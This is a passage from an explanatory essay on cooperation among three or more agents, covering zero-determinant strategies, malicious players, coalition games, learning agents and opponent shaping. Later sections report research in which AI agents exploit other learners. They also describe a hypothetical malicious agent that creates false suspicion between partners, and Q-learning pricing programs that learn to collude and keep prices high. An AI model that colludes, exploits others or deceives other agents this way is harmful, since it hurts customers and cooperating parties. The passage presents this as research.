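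A second reason is that relative payoffs sometimes matter. Murase and Baek simulated populations in which players tend to imitate those who earn more. Defensible strategies such as constant defection tended to spread in small populations, or where cooperation brought little benefit. Efficient strategies did better in larger populations, or where the benefit was greater, because cooperators met enough other cooperators to make up for being exploited. If A, B and C were the whole population, A and B would see C earning 2.33 to their 1.33 and tend to copy it. Companies that share a cluster and compete for the same customers may be in a similar position.

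When Murase and Baek added CAPRI to their three-player simulations, it became the most common strategy under all the conditions they tested, though its competitors remembered only one round. In a separate test, none of five million randomly generated strategies with five rounds of memory was more likely than chance to take over a CAPRI population. Murase and Baek have not proved that this holds for every possible strategy when there are three or more players.

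An agent whose owner judges it by how many jobs it completes has little reason to care about C's lead. If C always defects, defensibility means giving up a quarter of what the agent could earn. The agent may still want protection against B, and it can have this without comparing itself to C, because A and B are in effect playing a two-player prisoner's dilemma when C always defects. Murase and Baek's TFT-ATFT strategy meets all three requirements in the two-player game and needs only two rounds of memory. After A withholds by mistake, both players withhold in the next round, then A contributes alone, and then both contribute again.

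If A and B used TFT-ATFT with each other and ignored C, neither could outscore the other, and both would earn about 1.33. They would first need to be fairly sure that C was unresponsive, because an agent that exploits others gains from being ignored.

### How one player can tie the others' payoffs to its own

A player can also control how its payoff compares with the others' without requiring equal payoffs. Press and Dyson discovered in 2012 that one player in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can force a linear relation between the two players' payoffs, whatever the other does. *Zero-determinant alliances in multiplayer social dilemmas* (Hilbe, Traulsen and colleagues, 2014) extended this result to symmetric social dilemmas with any number of players. Strategies that do this are called *zero-determinant* because a determinant in the original proof equals zero.

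A simpler argument also shows why these strategies work. Suppose A decides whether to contribute by looking only at the last round. Over a long game, A's share of contributions is the same whether we count from round 1 or from round 2. So A's chance of contributing in the next round, minus 1 if it has just contributed, must average zero. If A sets its chances so that this difference equals some combination of the players' payoffs whatever happened in the last round, that combination must average zero too.

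The relation that A can enforce is

π_others = sπ_A + (1 − s)l,

where π_A is A's average payoff and π_others is the average payoff of the other players. A chooses the slope, s, and the baseline, l. In the public goods game with n players, it contributes with probability

- 1 + φ[(1 − s)(l − x) − w/(n − 1)] if it has just contributed;
- φ[(1 − s)(l − x) + j/(n − 1)] if it has just withheld.

Here x is A's payoff in the last round, j is the number of other players that contributed, w is the number that withheld, and φ is a positive number that sets how strongly A reacts. In other dilemmas, A multiplies the last term in each bracket by the payoff gap between a defector and a cooperator in the same round.

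Different choices of s and l produce different kinds of strategy:

- *Fair* (s = 1). A earns exactly the average of the others.
- *Extortionate* (l is the payoff when nobody contributes, and s is between 0 and 1). The others gain only a fraction s of what A gains above that level.
- *Generous* (l is the payoff when everyone contributes, and s is between 0 and 1). A bears a larger share of any shortfall from full cooperation.
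- *Equalizer* (s = 0). The others' average payoff is l, whatever they do.

The simplest fair strategy is *proportional tit-for-tat*. With three players, A always contributes if both others did, contributes half the time if one did, and withholds if neither did. A fair strategy is not necessarily defensible. With ρ = 2, if B always contributes and C never does, A earns 1.5, B earns 1 and C earns 2, so A matches the average of B and C but falls behind C.

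Controlling the others' payoffs can also lower a player's own. Suppose A uses an equalizer to hold the average of B and C at 1.5. If B and C always contribute, A contributes in a quarter of rounds and earns 2.25. If they never contribute, A must contribute in three quarters of rounds and earns 0.75, less than the 1 it could guarantee itself by withholding. Pan, Hao and colleagues (2015) found in *Zero-Determinant Strategies in Iterated Public Goods Game* that a player cannot use these strategies to fix its own payoff.

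The formula works only if every result is a valid probability, and this limits what one player can enforce. According to Hilbe and colleagues, a single player can be an equalizer only if n is at most 2ρ/(ρ − 1), which is four at ρ = 2. Even with three players, A can then fix the others' average only between 1.33 and 1.67. There is a similar limit on the *extortion factor*, 1/s, which is the ratio of A's gain to the others' average gain. When a limit applies, it is

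(n − 1)ρ/((n − 1)ρ − n).

At ρ = 2, this limit is 4 with three players and 3 with four, and it approaches 2 as the group grows. With three players and ρ at or below 1.5, there is no limit. Pan and colleagues likewise found that a single player is less able to control the rest in larger groups and at higher multipliers.

These results assume that all players move at once, but agents on a cluster may act one after another. In *Strategic enforcement of linear payoff relations*, Taha, Mersal and Brikaa (2026) found that when three players move in a fixed order, the first mover can fix the total payoff of the other two or extort them. In their numerical example, each player earns 4 if all cooperate and 1 if all defect. One equalizer strategy fixes the other two players' total at 5.75. With one extortionate strategy, the first mover earns 4.77 while two players who always cooperate earn 2.45 each.

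Taha and colleagues' example does not support their conclusion that taking turns makes a significant difference to zero-determinant strategies. Its payoffs are those of the public goods game at ρ = 2 on a different scale, and the limits are the same. The first mover can set the other two players' total payoff only between 4 and 6, which corresponds to averages between 1.33 and 1.67 on the scale used here. Their formula suggests a range of 2 to 8, but totals outside 4 to 6 do not give valid probabilities. The extortion factor also has the same limit of 4. In an endless game with these payoffs, it does not matter who moves first, because each player can count a cycle as starting with its own move.

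### What a pair can enforce together

Hilbe and colleagues define an *alliance* as a group of players that coordinate on a joint strategy. If k allies all use the same s and l, they enforce the same kind of relation between their own average payoff and the outsiders' average, but with a different slope:

(s(n − 1) − (k − 1))/(n − k).

For a pair in a group of three, this is 2s − 1. The relation holds for any two players that use the same numbers, so A and B could in principle arrive at it without an agreement.

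The next table compares what A can enforce alone and with B at ρ = 2.

| | A alone | A and B together |
|---|---|---|
| Average payoff they can fix for the outsiders | 1.33 to 1.67 | 1 to 2 |
| Largest extortion factor | 4 | No limit |

An alliance can extort without limit if it makes up at least (ρ − 1)/ρ of the group, which is half at ρ = 2. Two players out of three always meet this condition. Even when C contributes in every round, they can hold its payoff to 1 and earn 1.75 each.

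But a relation between payoffs does not determine how high they are. Two extortionate players stop contributing when the third player always defects, just as two CAPRI players do. The table below compares four strategies that A and B might both use at ρ = 2, with s = 0.6 and φ = 1 for the zero-determinant ones. C either always withholds or plays whatever earns it the most.

| Strategy of A and B | Each member, if C always withholds | C, if it always withholds | Each member, if C plays its best reply | C, if it plays its best reply |
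|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always contribute | 1.33 | 2.33 | 1.33 | 2.33 |
| Generous | 1.21 | 1.84 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| CAPRI | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Extortionate | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.79 | 1.16 |

If A and B care only about their own earnings, the generous strategy is better than CAPRI. It earns them more when C always defects, and it gives a responsive C the same incentive to cooperate. It also applies the previous section's compromise of contributing less often when another agent withholds. A and B contribute in 63% of rounds if C never does and in every round if C always does, and they don't have to decide first what kind of agent C is.

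For this to work, s must be above 0.5. At exactly 0.5, C earns 2 whatever it does, and below that it earns more by withholding. *Evolutionary performance of zero-determinant strategies in multiplayer games* (Hilbe, Wu and colleagues, 2015) shows that in a group of n players, s must exceed 1 − 1/(n − 1). Players in larger groups must therefore be less generous. In simulations of evolving populations with s = 0.8, generous strategies were the most common in groups of fewer than six, while more selfish ones succeeded in larger groups. The paper suggests alliances as one possible remedy.

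Generous players also need only one round of memory to recover from mistakes. If all three use the strategy in the table and make mistakes in 1% of their moves, they still contribute about 97.6% of the time. CAPRI players need a longer memory because they must recover without letting anyone outscore them.

Murase and Baek object that policymakers can hardly retaliate at random, as most zero-determinant strategies require. A software agent can easily randomize, but its partners may need many rounds to work out the probabilities it uses.

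## A third agent that wants to do harm

Threats and generous strategies work on an exploiting agent because they change what it earns. A malicious agent gives up earnings to harm A and B, so the same incentives may have little effect on it, or the opposite effect.

The effect depends on how much C values harming A and B. Suppose C values each unit that A or B loses as much as h units of its own payoff. An exploiting agent has h = 0. In the public goods game with ρ = 2, A and B threaten to stop contributing for good unless C contributes. Compared with mutual withholding, full cooperation gives C 1 more per round but gives A and B 2 more between them, so even a very patient C will give in only if h is below 0.5. If A and B stop contributing while C withholds, C loses 1.33 and they lose 0.67 between them, so C welcomes the punishment if h is above 2.

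As with a constant defector, A and B should make their cooperation depend only on each other's behavior. Excluding C still works, because it removes C's ability to do damage as well as its income.

If A and B can't exclude C, they have to plan for the worst it can do. In the public goods game this changes little, since withholding is already C's most harmful move. In Fader and Hauser's graded game, C can do more damage by going below 1.40. Dropping to 1.30, the lowest number allowed, cuts its own payoff from 18.4 to 3.6 and theirs from 13.6 to 4.9 each, even if they adjust to the new coalition action of 1.43. A and B still do better with restraint, and if they prepare for malice by choosing 1.43 but C turns out to be an ordinary constant defector at 1.40, they lose only 0.1 each.

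If C can take everything that regrows in a shared stock, A and B save nothing by holding back. On a cluster that displays only its total load, C could run a few extra jobs at the right moment and make A and B suspect each other.

### The price of malice

Moscibroda, Schmid and Wattenhofer (2006), in *When Selfish Meets Evil*, proposed a measure of how much malicious players harm a group of selfish ones. They divide the total cost in the worst equilibrium by the lowest total cost that full cooperation could achieve. The *price of malice* is this ratio with b malicious players, divided by the same ratio with none. A value of 2 means malice doubles the inefficiency that selfishness already causes. The total costs exclude the malicious players' own costs.

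Their example is a game about computer viruses. Each computer in a grid either inoculates itself, at a cost of 1, or stays unprotected and risks an infection that costs L. A virus then starts at a random computer and spreads to every unprotected computer connected to it. In a network of n computers, a computer in a connected group of k unprotected computers has an expected cost of Lk/n, so it will inoculate if k is larger than n/L. Inoculation resembles restraint on a shared resource because it also protects the neighbours. The malicious computers claim to be inoculated but are not.

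In a grid of 11 columns with 11 computers each, and with L = 11, a computer tolerates a group of up to 11. In one equilibrium, every second column inoculates, the six columns in between do not, and each computer has an expected cost of 1. If one computer in an inoculated column falsely claims to be inoculated, it connects the two columns beside it into a group of 23, and the expected cost of the 22 honest computers in that group rises to 2.09.

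| Malicious computers | What the honest ones believe | Average cost per honest computer |
|---|---|---|
| None | There are none | 1.00 |
| One | There are none | 1.20 |
| Five, one in each inoculated column | There are none | 4.10 |
| One | There is one, and it could be anywhere | 0.77 |

With five liars, all the unprotected columns form a single group, and the honest computers would have done much better if all of them had inoculated. Moscibroda and colleagues show that when the honest computers suspect nothing, the price of malice grows roughly as 1 + b²/L + b³/(sL), where s is the number of honest computers. Once there are enough liars to connect all the unprotected computers, the price of malice is of the order of L.

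The last row of the table shows the opposite effect. Here the honest computers know that one computer is lying, and each prepares for the liar to be in the worst possible place. One equilibrium has an extra inoculated computer in the middle of each unprotected column, which splits the column into two groups of five. Even a well-placed liar can then connect only 11 computers. The extra protection prevents more loss than it causes, so the honest computers end up better off than if there had been no liar.

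Moscibroda and colleagues call this gain the *Fear Factor* and prove that it can't exceed 48/√π, or about 27. The bound doesn't show how large the gain usually is. The gain depends on players overestimating their risk, and Moscibroda and colleagues expect it to shrink if players know roughly where the malicious ones are.

A malicious player can also prevent the others from settling on a choice. If it keeps switching between protected and unprotected, its neighbours may keep changing their choices in response. In some networks one such player cannot do this, but two always can if nobody suspects them.

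A network's designer can reduce these problems. *Individual Security and Network Design with Malicious Nodes* (2018) models network design and defence together, and finds that the designer can entirely avoid the losses from letting each node decide on its own defence, even when some nodes are malicious.

### When malice helps its victims

Selfish players can gain from another player's malice even when they don't overestimate the danger. Babaioff, Kleinberg and Papadimitriou (2008), in *Congestion Games with Malicious Players*, call this the "windfall of malice". They illustrate it with a three-player dilemma in which each player can collaborate, defect or inspect. Inspecting lowers the payoff of the inspector and of anyone who defects.

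They give no payoffs, but we can use those of the public goods game at ρ = 2. Suppose a player can spend its token on an inspection, which takes 0.5 from every player that withholds. In a single round, a selfish player will never inspect, so three selfish players all withhold and earn 1 each. If C is malicious, it will inspect when A and B withhold, leaving them with 0.5 each. But once A expects an inspection, it contributes, because it would gain 0.33 by withholding and lose 0.5 to the inspection. B does the same, and they earn 1.33 each.

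The windfall depends on C being short-sighted, and Babaioff and colleagues accordingly describe their malicious player as myopic. When A and B contribute, C's inspections no longer harm them and only keep them cooperating. If C could instead commit to inspecting in slightly less than two thirds of rounds, A and B would expect to lose slightly less than 0.33 by withholding. They would therefore withhold and earn about 0.67 each, half of what they earn beside the short-sighted C.

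Their main results concern road-like networks, where each player picks a route and delays rise with traffic. They define the price of malice as the rate at which the selfish players' delay increases when a malicious player takes over a small share of the traffic. This compares the same network with and without the malicious player, whereas the earlier definition compares two worst cases that may come from different networks. In some networks the rate is negative, so the selfish players' delay falls.

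*Fear in Mediation* shows that, in the congestion games that have the windfall, a mediator that proposes an action to each player cannot produce the same benefit without real malice, because no mediator can improve on the games' best equilibrium.

### Two players against a common opponent

In the examples so far, C harms both A and B through one shared resource. C may instead have to divide a limited budget between them. The standard model for this is the Colonel Blotto game, which Émile Borel formulated in 1921. Two players spread their budgets over several battlefields, and whoever commits more to a battlefield wins it. One side gains exactly what the other loses, so a malicious opponent and a greedy one behave identically.

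Kovenock and Roberson (2008), in *Coalitional Colonel Blotto Games with application to the economics of alliances*, study two players who each fight the same opponent on a separate front. A cares only about its own front and B only about its own. The game has three steps:

1. A and B may transfer part of their budgets to each other.
2. C sees the result and divides its budget between the two fronts.
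3. Each front is fought as a separate Blotto game.

When a front has many battlefields, the side with the smaller budget wins, on average, a share of the front equal to half the ratio of its budget to the other side's. A side with a budget of 50 against 100 wins 25% on average.

Suppose the fronts are equally valuable, A has a budget of 100, B has 10 and C has 100. C sends 68.4 against A and 31.6 against B, because one more unit would then gain C about 0.5% of a front's value on either front. The table shows what happens if A gives part of its budget to B.

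| A's gift to B | C's force against A | C's force against B | Share A wins | Share B wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.4 | 31.6 | 65.8% | 15.8% |
| 10 | 57.6 | 42.4 | 68.0% | 23.6% |
| 15 | 53.9 | 46.1 | 68.3% | 27.1% |
| 30 | 47.1 | 52.9 | 66.4% | 37.8% |
| 40 | 45.2 | 54.8 | 62.3% | 45.6% |

A gains by giving B 10 units, even though B never repays them. The gift makes B's front harder to win, so C moves 10.8 units there to keep its advantage. A has lost 10 units but faces 10.8 fewer, and because A was already the stronger side on its front, its share goes up. The best gift for A is about 15 units. If it gives more than about 32, it does worse than if it had given nothing.

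A and B need no contract, because A's reward comes from C's reaction. But C must see the gift before dividing its forces, and A must be unable to take the gift back. If C had already committed 68.4 against A, a gift of 10 would reduce A's share to 62.0%.

Kovenock and Roberson also derive when such a gift exists. It always goes from the player whose budget is larger, both absolutely and relative to the value of its front. For equally valuable fronts, the conditions are as follows:

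- If C outspends both players on their fronts, A must have more than 5.8 times B's budget.
- If A outspends the force that C sends against it, the combined budget of A and B, divided by C's, must exceed 2√(B's budget/A's budget). In the example, this is 1.1 against 0.63.
- If C sends nothing against A, then A already wins everything and has no reason to give.

Kovenock and Roberson suggest that the model may help explain American aid to the Soviet Union in the Second World War, which drew German forces east. The example fits the model's structure, but the two countries also shared an interest in defeating Germany, and the model deliberately leaves out shared interests.

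*Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 review by Paarporn and Marden, reports later research showing that a player acting alone can never gain by publicly throwing away part of its budget, but can sometimes gain by surrendering part of what it is fighting over. Suppose A has a budget of 20 and a front worth 100, B has a budget of 80 and a front worth 500, and C has a budget of 100. C sends 10.6 of its budget against A, and A keeps 73.6 of its front's value on average. If A hands over 20 of that value at the start, the rest is no longer worth attacking, so C sends everything against B and A keeps 80. B's expected winnings fall from 224 to 200, so a common opponent can also give A a reason to act at B's expense.

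Defence becomes much harder if C needs only one success. Paarporn and Marden report that a defender who must protect all n weak points does only as well as if the attacker had n times its actual budget. If A and B together match C's budget and have five weak points to protect, they hold all five only 10% of the time. To reach 50%, they need five times C's budget.

These results assume that everyone knows the budgets and what each front is worth. Paarporn and Marden say that researchers are actively studying incomplete information, repeated decisions, larger numbers of competitors, and opponents whose behaviour a player must learn.

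### Equilibria that tolerate arbitrary players

A and B may not know which agent is malicious, or whether any is. An equilibrium *tolerates k arbitrary players* if everyone else's strategy remains a best reply no matter which k players behave arbitrarily or what they do. Eliaz introduced the idea in *Fault Tolerant Implementation* (2002). As Babaioff and colleagues explain, it covers cases where up to k players are faulty but nobody knows which ones or exactly how many.

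An ordinary equilibrium has k = 0, and many cooperative ones fail at k = 1. For example, A and B can sustain restraint without C in the cluster that stays up as long as two of the three agents hold back. But A's restraint is wasted if B behaves arbitrarily and stops holding back, and unnecessary if C unexpectedly holds back. Tolerance at k = 1 requires that A's best choice not depend on what any single other agent does.

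In a single round of the public goods game, universal withholding meets this requirement for any k, since withholding is always the best reply. To make universal contribution equally robust at ρ = 2, an outside party would have to fine every withholder more than 0.33. The fine has to come from outside because the agents' own threats depend on how the others respond.

The difficulty remains when the game is repeated. Suppose A and B each contribute until the other withholds, and both ignore C. If C follows a fixed plan, it cannot upset this arrangement, but an arbitrary C might contribute only after rounds in which A withheld. A could then earn 1.67 a round instead of 1.33 by abandoning B. If B is instead the arbitrary player and always contributes, A's best reply is to exploit it.

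A and B can still get a weaker guarantee. A can be sure of 1 a round by always withholding. If it instead contributes but stops as soon as B withholds, its total payoff can fall at most 0.33 below the total it would be sure of by always withholding. This limits A's loss if it wrongly trusts B, even if A's strategy is not the best reply to everything the other agents might do.

### Does a common enemy produce cooperation?

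In the models above, a common enemy unites a group only if it makes restraint more valuable relative to selfishness. The inspector does this by penalising withholding, and the liar in the grid does it by making inoculation seem more urgent.

An enemy that destroys part of the pool can have the opposite effect. If C withholds and also destroys a fifth of the pool at ρ = 2, the effective multiplier is 1.6. The discount factor that A and B need rises from 0.50 to 0.88, and their gain from cooperating falls from 0.33 each to 0.07. If C destroys a quarter of the pool, they gain nothing from cooperating.

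Competition with another group can help A and B cooperate if the reward for winning depends on joint effort. Suppose each receives a bonus of 0.4 for beating a rival group, and they win only if both contribute. If one contributes, the other earns 1.73 by contributing too and 1.67 by withholding, so neither gains by withholding.

The theory of *super-additive cooperation*, which Efferson and colleagues published in 2024, adds a condition about repetition. It holds that neither repeated interaction nor competition between groups reliably sustains cooperation by itself, but that the two together do, even between people meeting for the first time. Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, tested this on agents built from three small open-weight models. Each tournament had six agents in all, running on the same model, and they played repeated two-player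 prisoner's dilemmas under one of three conditions:

- *Repetition only.* Every agent played every other, with the goal of a high personal score.
- *Competition only.* Two teams of three played only against each other, with the goal of a high team score.
- *Both.* Every agent played teammates and rivals, with both goals.

The researchers labeled the moves "action a" and "action b" in the prompts to avoid suggesting cooperation. Agents could leave a match early and revised their plans every five rounds. To measure cooperation with strangers, the researchers hid the opponent's name and team in the first round of each match. They ran each condition five times per model.

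| Model | Measure | Repetition only | Competition only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | All moves | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Qwen3 | First moves | 27% | 26% | 39% |
| Phi-4 | All moves | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Phi-4 | First moves | 29% | 29% | 43% |
| Cogito | All moves | 50% | 59% | 55% |
| Cogito | First moves | 61% | 71% | 65% |

Qwen3 and Phi-4 cooperated most when the conditions were combined, mainly because they cooperated more with teammates. Cogito cooperated most under competition alone. Tonini and Galke suggest that Cogito understood the game less well, since it did worse on questions about the rules and the opponent's behaviour.

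The experiment does not isolate the effect of having a rival, because the agents' goals also changed between conditions. Two teammates who both cooperate add 6 points to their team's score, compared with 5 if one defects and 2 if both defect. An agent that wants a high team score should therefore cooperate with teammates whether or not a rival team exists. Testing the common-enemy effect would require a condition with a shared score and no rivals.

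The first-move results have a similar problem. In the combined condition, two of an agent's five possible opponents are teammates, so the agent may cooperate with a stranger simply because the stranger could be a teammate. Under competition alone, every stranger is a rival. The differences in first moves are also uncertain, since the 95% confidence intervals for the combined condition overlap with those for repetition alone in all three models.

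Tonini and Galke caution that larger models might behave differently and that small changes in wording can affect the results. The rivals were also copies of the same model trying to score well, and none of them would have given up points to do harm. The experiment therefore offers some evidence that team goals increase cooperation within teams, but it did not test how a pair responds to a malicious third agent.

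## Agents that learn by trial and error

The strategies described so far came from people who had studied the game or from a search through many candidates. Many software agents start without a strategy and learn one from experience. An *independent learner* does this alone, by tracking its own payoffs and shifting towards the actions that have produced the highest ones. It treats the other agents as part of its environment.

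### How a learner updates its behaviour

Q-learning, a simple and widely studied method, keeps a table of ratings. Each rating estimates what the agent will earn, now and later, by taking a certain action in a certain situation. After every round, in the version that Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, describe, the agent changes only the rating of what it has just done:

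new rating = (1 − α) × old rating + α × (payoff + δ × best rating in the next situation).

The learning rate, α, sets how quickly new experience replaces old. The agent usually takes the action with the highest rating, but sometimes it picks one at random, because otherwise it could not discover that an action it rarely takes has become worthwhile.

Suppose A and B learn in this way in the public goods game at ρ = 2, and C always withholds. To keep the example short, A and B remember nothing about earlier rounds, rate each move only by its immediate payoff, and use a high learning rate of 0.6. Both have been contributing, and they rate contributing at 1.33 and withholding at 1.00. In round 1, A tries withholding.

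| Round | A | B | Payoffs (A, B) | A's ratings afterwards (contribute, withhold) | B's ratings afterwards (contribute, withhold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Withholds as an experiment | Contributes | 1.67, 0.67 | 1.33, 1.40 | 0.93, 1.00 |
| 2 | Withholds | Withholds | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.33, 1.16 | 0.93, 1.00 |
| 3 | Contributes | Withholds | 0.67, 1.67 | 0.93, 1.16 | 0.93, 1.40 |
| 4 | Withholds | Withholds | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.93, 1.06 | 0.93, 1.16 |

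A earns more when it experiments with withholding, so it keeps withholding. B cannot tell an experiment from a defection. It learns only that contributing has just earned 0.67, so it stops contributing too. In round 3, A goes back to contributing because it still rates contributing at 1.33, a value from when B also contributed. But B is now withholding, so A learns that contributing earns less than withholding, and from then on both withhold.

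If two agents each move at random in 10% of rounds, then about once every ten rounds one will withhold while the other contributes. Cooperation restarts only when both happen to contribute in the same round, which takes about 400 rounds on average.

A and B have trouble because each is learning about a partner that is also learning. Q-learning finds the best policy for a single agent in a stable environment, given enough exploration, but Calvano and colleagues point out that no such guarantee exists when several learners interact. C does not cause this difficulty, because it always defects and is therefore the easiest player to learn about.

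Agents without memory cannot reciprocate, so in this example even perfect reasoners would end up withholding. With memory, by the folk theorem, A and B have an equilibrium in which both contribute, provided that δ is at least 0.5, but they still have to find it. If A contributes after a round in which both withheld, it loses 0.33 immediately and gains later only if B responds by contributing. If B hasn't yet learned to respond, A's rating of contributing falls. B has the same problem, so each needs the other to learn first.

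### Learners beside a stubborn player

*Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Hughes, Anthony and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem in games where the players divide a fixed prize. Unlike with a shared resource, whatever A and B gain by cooperating comes from C. An *alliance dilemma* arises when, given how C behaves, A and B face a social dilemma between themselves. Hughes and his co-authors generated 1,000 symmetric three-player games in which each player had two actions, and tried eleven fixed behaviours for a "stubborn" third player. In 54% of the games, at least one behaviour created an alliance dilemma. The dilemmas were more common when the stubborn player was more predictable.

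They then examined two of these games closely, with learners that gradually adjusted their probability of choosing each action. In *Matching*, the player whose action differs from the other two gets nothing, and the other two split the prize. In *Odd One Out*, the player whose action differs takes the whole prize. In both games, all three share the prize equally if their actions match. The table shows A's and B's shares of the prize. To ally, a player picks the opposite of the stubborn player's action in Matching and the same action in Odd One Out.

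| Game | Both ally | Only one allies | Neither allies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | 1/2 each | 0 for the ally, 1/2 for the other | 1/3 each |
| Odd One Out | 1/3 each | 0 for the ally, 1 for the other | 0 each |

In Matching, the learners ended up with 1/3 each from every starting point except the alliance. In Odd One Out, they ended up with nothing, although they could have averaged 3/8 each by independently matching the stubborn player three quarters of the time.

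The failure in Matching is more telling because the alliance is an equilibrium even in a single round, since neither ally could gain by leaving it. But a player that allies earns less than one that doesn't if there is any chance that its partner will not ally. There is always such a chance while both are still experimenting, so both learn to avoid the alliance.

The team also built a longer game called Gifting. Each player starts with five chips of its own colour and on each turn must give one away or discard it. Whoever holds the most chips at the end wins, and tied winners share the prize. Two players that exchange chips can therefore tie for first place and earn 1/2 each. Three independent learners soon stopped giving and tied at 1/3 each. This result is weaker evidence against learning, because the game has a known end and perfectly rational, self-interested players may also discard everything.

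When the researchers replaced one learner with a program that copied another learner's moves, the copied learner began to give, and it tied with the program for first place. The learner could join a coalition with a partner that already reciprocated, but two learners did not develop reciprocity together.

Contracts solved this problem. Before moving, each player could propose a contract that named a partner and an action for each of them. If two players made the same proposal, the game forced both to carry it out. Two learners that could make contracts consistently shared the prize and left a third, which could not, with nothing. When all three could make contracts, they competed for partners.

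In a less strict version, players had six time steps to keep a promise and received a penalty of 1 for breaking it. Early in training, the learners broke promises because they acted at random, which could have taught them never to sign. The researchers therefore made them sign some randomly chosen contracts during training. The learners learned to exchange chips, but less than under binding contracts. In both versions the players make explicit agreements, so these alliances are not implicit coalitions.

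Later work shows that learners can sometimes cooperate without contracts. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) cites a result by Bertrand and co-authors that two Q-learners training against each other can learn to cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A and B are in effect playing that game when C always withholds, so the failures above don't rule out a coalition between independent learners.

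### Harvesting a commons

Learners that share a stock must also work out why their catch has changed. Danassis, Erden and Faltings (2021), in *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal*, trained up to 64 agents on a model of a commercial fishery. An agent's catch rises with its effort and with the size of the stock, and the remaining fish then breed.

Under their equations, two agents can sustain a shared stock by holding back, even if a third is greedy. For example, a fishery might have a natural stock of 2 units and a growth rate of 1, with each agent at full effort catching a quarter of the stock each round. Three agents at full effort leave a quarter, which then grows at most 2.7-fold, so the stock eventually shrinks by about a third each round. If agents A and B halve their effort while C stays at full effort, the stock settles at 1.23 units. A and B then catch 0.15 units each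 per round, and C catches 0.31.

Danassis and colleagues' agents could see only their own past actions and rewards, not the stock or each other. If A's catch fell, A could not tell whether B, C or poor growth was responsible. The researchers note that the chance of an agent adjusting its behaviour in the right direction falls exponentially as more agents learn at once.

They therefore showed every agent the same repeating sequence of numbers, unrelated to the fish. Agents could learn to link their effort to the current number, for example by taking turns or leaving the stock alone in some rounds. Combined earnings rose by 258% on average, but a few extreme cases may account for much of that average, since the largest gain was 3,306%. The range of conditions in which the stock survived widened by 46% on average. All the agents were learners, so the experiment does not show whether two agents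 could use the signal to coordinate if a third ignored it.

According to Danassis and colleagues, researchers in most earlier harvesting experiments either added a term to each agent's reward or let agents influence one another, for example through punishment. In one experiment, agents divided the resource into territories, which can increase inequality.

Agents that train together may also learn habits that work only with each other. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) tests for this with over 50 environments, including several for harvesting a commons, and over 250 scenarios. Agents can train in an environment for as long as the researchers like, but at test time they meet programs they have never trained against, which may be aggressive or passive.

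Agapiou and colleagues call a scenario *resident mode* when the trained agents outnumber the newcomers, and *visitor mode* when the newcomers are in the majority. Putting two trained agents with an unfamiliar C would test, in resident mode, whether the two still cooperate. The main score is the trained agents' average payoff, so it doesn't penalise them if C earns more.

### Shaping how others learn

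A learner can do better if it considers how its actions will change what the others learn. This is called *opponent shaping*. If B is learning, A can play tit-for-tat, so that B learns from experience to contribute.

One group of methods predicts how the other player will update its behaviour, which requires that player's internal settings or an estimate of them. Another group lets the shaper learn how it influences the other player over a long series of games. The ordinary learner updates after every game, while the shaper updates only at the end of the series, so the shaper's score includes the effects of what it taught the other player.

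*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes Advantage Alignment, a method for two or more agents that Duque and co-authors developed in 2025. An *advantage* is how much better an action turns out than the agent's usual behaviour in the same situation. For each of the other agents, the method adds a term that multiplies the shaper's past advantages by that agent's current advantage. The shaper therefore has a reason to help the others if it has been doing well and to hurt them if it has been doing badly.

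With three players, this has the attribution problem described in earlier sections. A's past advantages enter the formula in the same way for B and for C, so A rewards both for an action even if only B took it.

*Leading the Pack* (Souly, Willi and colleagues, 2023) tested shaping with three to five players in four games. Their three-player prisoner's dilemma has the same payoffs as the public goods game at ρ = 2, on a different scale. In every three-player game, a single shaper exploited the ordinary learners. Even so, total payoffs were usually higher with shaping than in a group of only ordinary learners.

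A simple example shows how both can happen. Suppose A and B are patient learners and C, the shaper, always withholds after a round in which A or B withheld. If both contributed, C contributes in the next round slightly more than half the time. A or B gains 0.33 by withholding once but loses slightly more than that, on average, in the next round, so both have just enough reason to keep contributing. They earn about 1.67 each and C earns about 2.17, compared with 1 each if nobody contributed and 2 each if everyone did.

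The results were less consistent with more players, especially in games where most of the group had to cooperate before anyone benefited. In the prisoner's dilemma, total payoffs were highest when about a third of the players were shapers, and fell when shapers became the majority and exploited the remaining learners too heavily. Two shapers and one learner did coordinate in three-player games that needed two cooperators, with one shaper cooperating and the other defecting. But Souly and colleagues had trained their shapers as a group, so this does not show that shapers that had not trained together would coordinate on which of them cooperates.

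Shaping also works on language models. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) reports that in a two-player game of chicken, a shaper earned 2.98 and held its opponent to 1.01, whereas two ordinary learners averaged 2 each.

These shapers pursued their own payoffs, so the experiments demonstrate exploitation but not malice. A malicious C could teach A and B to stop cooperating with each other, for example by contributing only after rounds in which one of them withheld, so that withholding seemed to bring a reward. C would lose 0.33 each time it contributed. Once A and B had both settled on withholding, C could stop contributing, and the pair would have lost its gain from cooperating. As in the trace above, they might need a long time to recover.

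### Pricing algorithms that learned restraint

The strongest evidence that independent learners can cooperate comes from simulated markets. As in Fader and Hauser's game, keeping prices high is a form of restraint among sellers, but it makes their customers pay more.

Calvano and colleagues had Q-learning programs compete as sellers, each choosing from 15 prices. Each program saw the prices from the previous round but could not send messages, and it experimented less often over time. The researchers measured success as a *profit gain*, which is 0% if profits are what they would be in a single competitive round and 100% if the sellers maximise their joint profit. Over 1,000 sessions, pairs of sellers averaged 85%.

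To find out why prices stayed high, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for one round. The other then cut its own, and in most cases both returned to the old prices after five to seven rounds. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. Programs that had no memory or counted only the current round's profit gained little, so the high prices depended on the programs' reactions to each other.

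No program learned to punish forever. Calvano and colleagues explain that the programs' own experiments would sooner or later have triggered such a punishment and trapped both sellers in it. Any reciprocal strategy that survived training therefore had to include a way back to cooperation.

### A third seller, and one that does not go along

Adding sellers made coordination harder, partly because each program had many more ratings to learn.

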